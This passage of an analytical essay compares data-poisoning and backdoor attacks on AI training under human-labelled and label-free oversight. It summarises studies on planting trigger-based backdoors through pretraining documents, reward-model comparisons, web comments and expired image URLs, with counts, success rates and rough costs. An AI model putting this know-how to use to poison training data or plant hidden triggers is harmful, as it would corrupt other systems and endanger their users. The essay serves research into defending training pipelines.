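| Judge | Both: a reward model with labels; an AI judge or the model's own vote without | Its supplier, insiders, anyone who writes text it reads | Verified answers, a second judge |
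| Training objective | Both | The developer's staff, intruders with access to the code | Code review, tests of the finished model |

Five of an attacker's seven options exist with or without human labels. Removing the labels also removes some checks, because raters read the prompts and answers as well as choosing between answers.

### 250 documents

Pretraining data are the most important shared channel. InstructGPT and the models used in CCS, ICM and TTRL all began as pretrained models, so an attacker who corrupts the pretraining text doesn't need to know which kind of oversight will follow.

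Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this channel in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, and half or twice as much for some of the smaller models. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, aiming to make the models write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

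The test compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked just as reliably on the largest model, although the share was about 22 times smaller. Doubling the training text for a model of fixed size didn't stop it either.

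Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the success rate with

success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

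*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, across 161 fine-tuning runs with a different backdoor. In those runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Honest labels on ordinary prompts failed to protect a reward model in much the same way. Clean examples do counteract attacks meant to change a model's behavior in general, which is why label flips without a trigger had to reach 25% or more.

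Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured that other kind of damage. They corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and found that perplexity on clean text rose by a fraction of roughly

Δ = C · εᵃ.

If k of N documents are poisoned, the poisoned share ε is k/N, so with k fixed, ten times as much clean text divides the damage by 10ᵃ. The exponent a varied with model size and training length. A simple backdoor is therefore better measured by the number of poisoned documents, and a general loss of quality by their share of the data.

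### A harder backdoor needs more

Gibberish is easy to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues' main experiment stopped after pretraining. When they later trained one of their language-switching models on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. But that training directly targeted the planted behavior, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to guess which examples to use.

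A more dangerous behavior needed far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent issue a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's computer. They then put every model through clean training, as a developer would. With 250 poisoned documents, agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters never issued the command.

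With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent issued it at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 11% with another. On a single attempt, the figures were 51% and 2%. Larger agents were easier to corrupt, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters, and results varied a lot between training runs.

This backdoor needed about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues' attack, but only about 240 times as many tokens. In Hu and colleagues' data, 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents averaging about 200 tokens each, compared with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaging 1,680. Anthropic, which took part in the earlier study, says in its own account that an attacker who can get one web page into the training data can make the page longer. It argues that access limits attackers more than the number of examples does.

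*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how hard that access is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. Of the pages in a large web crawl, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments inserted in a simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker who needs 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, and all of them accepted the post, about 6,300 would be enough.

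Even 190,000 is probably too low for Souly and colleagues' attack. The inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than 250 long documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite scraped text before training. In the researchers' tests, this removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

The same researchers tested whether such comments could make a model favor one brand over another. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favored brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the gap fell below 3 points, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found. This attack had no trigger, which may explain the difference, since ordinary training can contradict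 a general preference more easily than a response to a rare signal.

### Three images, 250 documents or two raters

The table sets the main attacks side by side, starting with the one that needs the fewest examples.

| Attack | Examples | Share of the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an encoder misclassify one picture | 3 captioned images | 0.0001% | Worked in 40% of trials |
| Reverse a reward model's judgement after a trigger | 212 comparisons | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger fell below chance |
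| Make a language model write gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Make an encoder misclassify any picture with a patch | 300 captioned images | 0.01% | Worked on about half of such pictures |
| Make an assistant obey harmful requests after a trigger | About 2,100 comparisons | 5% | Worked in the finished assistant |

Reversing a reward model requires the second-smallest number of examples among these attacks but the second-largest share of the dataset. It requires fewer examples than the backdoor in the encoder but 50 times the share, because preference datasets are much smaller than image datasets.

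The choice of unit can greatly change the comparison. Carlini and Terzis compare their three images with an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning that needed 0.1% of the data, and put the difference at a factor of 1,000. But 0.1% of the earlier attack's dataset was 50 pictures, so by count the factor is about 17.

Measuring the attacks in accomplices or tokens changes the order again. If 40 raters share the work equally, two of them produce 5% of the comparisons, so the most demanding attack in the table might take only two accomplices. The attack on pretraining requires more text than the one on the assistant, since its 250 documents hold 420,000 tokens, while 2,100 prompts of 50 tokens each would hold 105,000.

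The two kinds of attack could also be compared by price, but nobody seems to have published a price for corrupting a rater that could be set against the price of poisoning data. *LAION-400M* is a list of web addresses for about 400 million captioned images, and someone who buys an expired address can replace the image there. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, poisoning 0.01% of the collection this way would cost about $60, or about 0.15 cents for each of 40,000 images.

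These figures can't show whether label-based or label-free oversight is safer, even when expressed in a unit that suits both. Writing gibberish is much simpler than obeying any harmful request. Carlini and Terzis trained their encoders for 30 passes over the data, so each model saw the three images 90 times in total, whereas language models usually read most of their pretraining text once. Captions also work much like labels, so the encoder attacks are a poor example of what happens without human judgement.

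Rando and Tramèr got the 5% figure from a single dataset, so nobody knows whether a dataset ten times as large would require 21,000 corrupted comparisons or still only 2,100. Their attacker also writes the prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how many labels an attacker would have to corrupt if they controlled only the labels.

### Is a smaller set of channels always safer?

One argument that the attack surface must shrink doesn't seem to depend on any of these measurements. Removing labels leaves an attacker with a subset of the old channels, and a subset can't be larger than the whole.

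This holds if the developer adds nothing in place of the labels and the other channels stay as hard to attack as before. An AI judge violates the first condition because it has its own supplier and instructions. The second condition fails if the people who gave verdicts were also checking the other channels as they did so.

Suppose labels contribute L to the attack surface and all the other channels together contribute R, each weighed by damage and effort. If losing the labels makes the other channels m times as useful to an attacker, the total goes from L + R to mR. It shrinks only if

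L > (m − 1) · R.

With L at 6 and R at 4, the total starts at 10. It falls to 8 if m is 2 and rises to 12 if m is 3.

Labels could provide such a check in preference training. Rando and Tramèr suggest that training could be more robust if one person wrote each prompt and another judged the answers. An honest second rater would prefer the safer answer even when the prompt contained a trigger, which would work against the backdoor. If a developer then dropped the labels, the prompt writer would no longer face that check.

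But human labels don't catch every attack. Hu and colleagues trained their poisoned agents on about 9,400 human comparisons designed to make models safer, and the stronger attack's success rate on the largest agent fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Those comparisons presumably didn't contain the trigger. For that backdoor, m is close to 1, and removing the human labels would have weakened the defense very little.

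Clean training after pretraining can weaken some attacks, as it did with the brand preferences, but the clean examples don't need human labels. A developer who drops labels could keep that protection by training on trusted text instead. The subset argument therefore holds for only some systems, and one has to measure m to know which.

### One bit per comparison

Another general argument supports the opposite conclusion. A label on a pair of answers records only which one is better, so it carries at most one bit of information. A document can carry far more, so a channel that accepts documents should be more dangerous than one that accepts labels.

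An attacker can transmit more information through a document than through labels. Setting 2,100 labels transmits at most 2,100 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries up to 17.6 bits, so a single document of 1,680 tokens can hold nearly 30,000 bits, 14 times as much as all the labels together.

But the limit of one bit applies to each label the attacker could have changed, not each label they did change. Someone with access to all 42,500 comparisons can also choose which 212 to flip. There are about 2¹⁹²⁰ possible choices, which is about nine bits per flip. An intruder in a labeling firm's database has this freedom, but a rater who sees only a small batch doesn't.

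Capacity is also a poor guide to damage. "Prefer the harmful answer when this word appears" is a short instruction, and the labels don't have to describe any harmful answers because the model has already written them. In Souly and colleagues' 250 long poisoned documents, by contrast, most of the information was in random tokens that the attacker didn't need the model to remember. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 short documents contained slightly more text in total, yet the agent issued the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts.

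The argument works best for attacks that need specific new content. A document can teach a model a particular web address, but labels alone can't if no candidate answer contains it. Labels can still make existing behavior more common, which was enough to spread insecure code in the experiment with user votes.

### Correct labels on chosen examples

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* that an attacker can do harm by choosing inputs even when every label is correct. Their attacker knows the training data and the case to be misclassified, and can add any correctly labeled examples.

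One of their examples uses points between 0 and 1. The learner assumes that any positive points form a single interval, and it picks the longest interval that contains no known negative point. Suppose every point is negative, and the training data contain 0.3 and 0.7, both correctly labeled negative. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 long, so the learner marks the middle one as positive.

An attacker who wants the learner to get 0.9 wrong adds two more points, 0.15 and 0.5, also correctly labeled as negative. The gap from 0.7 to 1 is now the longest, and the learner marks 0.9 as positive. The same trick works for any point that isn't in the training data.

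The attack fails against a more cautious learner, which marks as positive only the shortest interval that covers the known positive points, and marks nothing if there are none. Adding correctly labeled points cannot make this learner less accurate. Whether correct labels protect a system therefore depends on how the learner classifies the points between its examples.

The results for more realistic classifiers are discouraging. If a straight line separates the two classes and examples can lie arbitrarily close to it, no learner can guarantee that few cases are open to attack. If there is a clear gap between the classes, a learner can guarantee this, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

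The picture improves when the attacker can add only t examples. For a class of rules with complexity d (its VC dimension), the best learner then needs roughly

m = d · t / ε

training examples to keep the share of attackable cases below ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. In this formula m is the number of clean examples. Doubling both m and t leaves ε the same, so here the share of poisoned data matters and adding clean data helps.

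Blum and colleagues' formula need not contradict Souly and colleagues' findings, because it describes a learner designed to resist the attack, and ordinary training isn't designed to do that. The formula also assumes that one of the allowed rules classifies everything correctly, which a developer can't check for photographs or chatbot answers.

The theorem implies that correctly labeled additions can't raise the overall error rate much above its usual bound, so the attacker can cause chosen mistakes but can't make the classifier bad in general. Chosen mistakes are enough for someone trying to get one malicious file past a detector.

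### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison would start with two copies of the same model, given the same prompts and the same job. One copy would learn from human comparisons and the other from an AI judge or its own votes. Both would have to reach similar quality without an attack, since a useless assistant can be very hard to corrupt. An attacker with a fixed budget of money, accounts and time would then pursue the same goal against each copy, and could use any channel and design a separate attack for each. Repeating the test with datasets of different sizes would show whether an attack's success depends on the number of corrupted examples or their share of the data.

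Nobody appears to have done this for language models. With images, some studies have done parts of it.

Huang and colleagues compared encoders trained on the same data with and without labels. The pictures with the trigger formed a separate group only when the encoder was trained with labels, and they did so even in a clean-label attack.

*Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) explains why false labels have this effect, using a simple linear model. Suppose the model scores a clean picture x of a dog at least τ higher for "dog" than for "cat", and scores the same picture with a trigger Δ at least τ higher for "cat". The scores of a linear model add up, so the trigger alone must favor "cat" by at least

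τ + τ = 2τ.

The trigger has to outweigh the dog's features by a margin of τ. Without labels, nothing forces the model to separate two nearly identical pictures.

But those attacks were built for training with labels, which gives label-free training an advantage. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* designed an attack for label-free encoders and found them about as vulnerable as ordinary classifiers. SimCLR's resistance to noise attacks likewise disappeared once attackers designed the noise for it.

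The choice of label-free method may also matter. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) suggests that encoders learn the trigger because it looks the same in both views of a picture, which makes the views easy to match. Methods that learn by solving a jigsaw of the picture or predicting its rotation don't match views, so the researchers expect them to resist this attack. A fair test would therefore need several label-free methods, with an attack designed for each.
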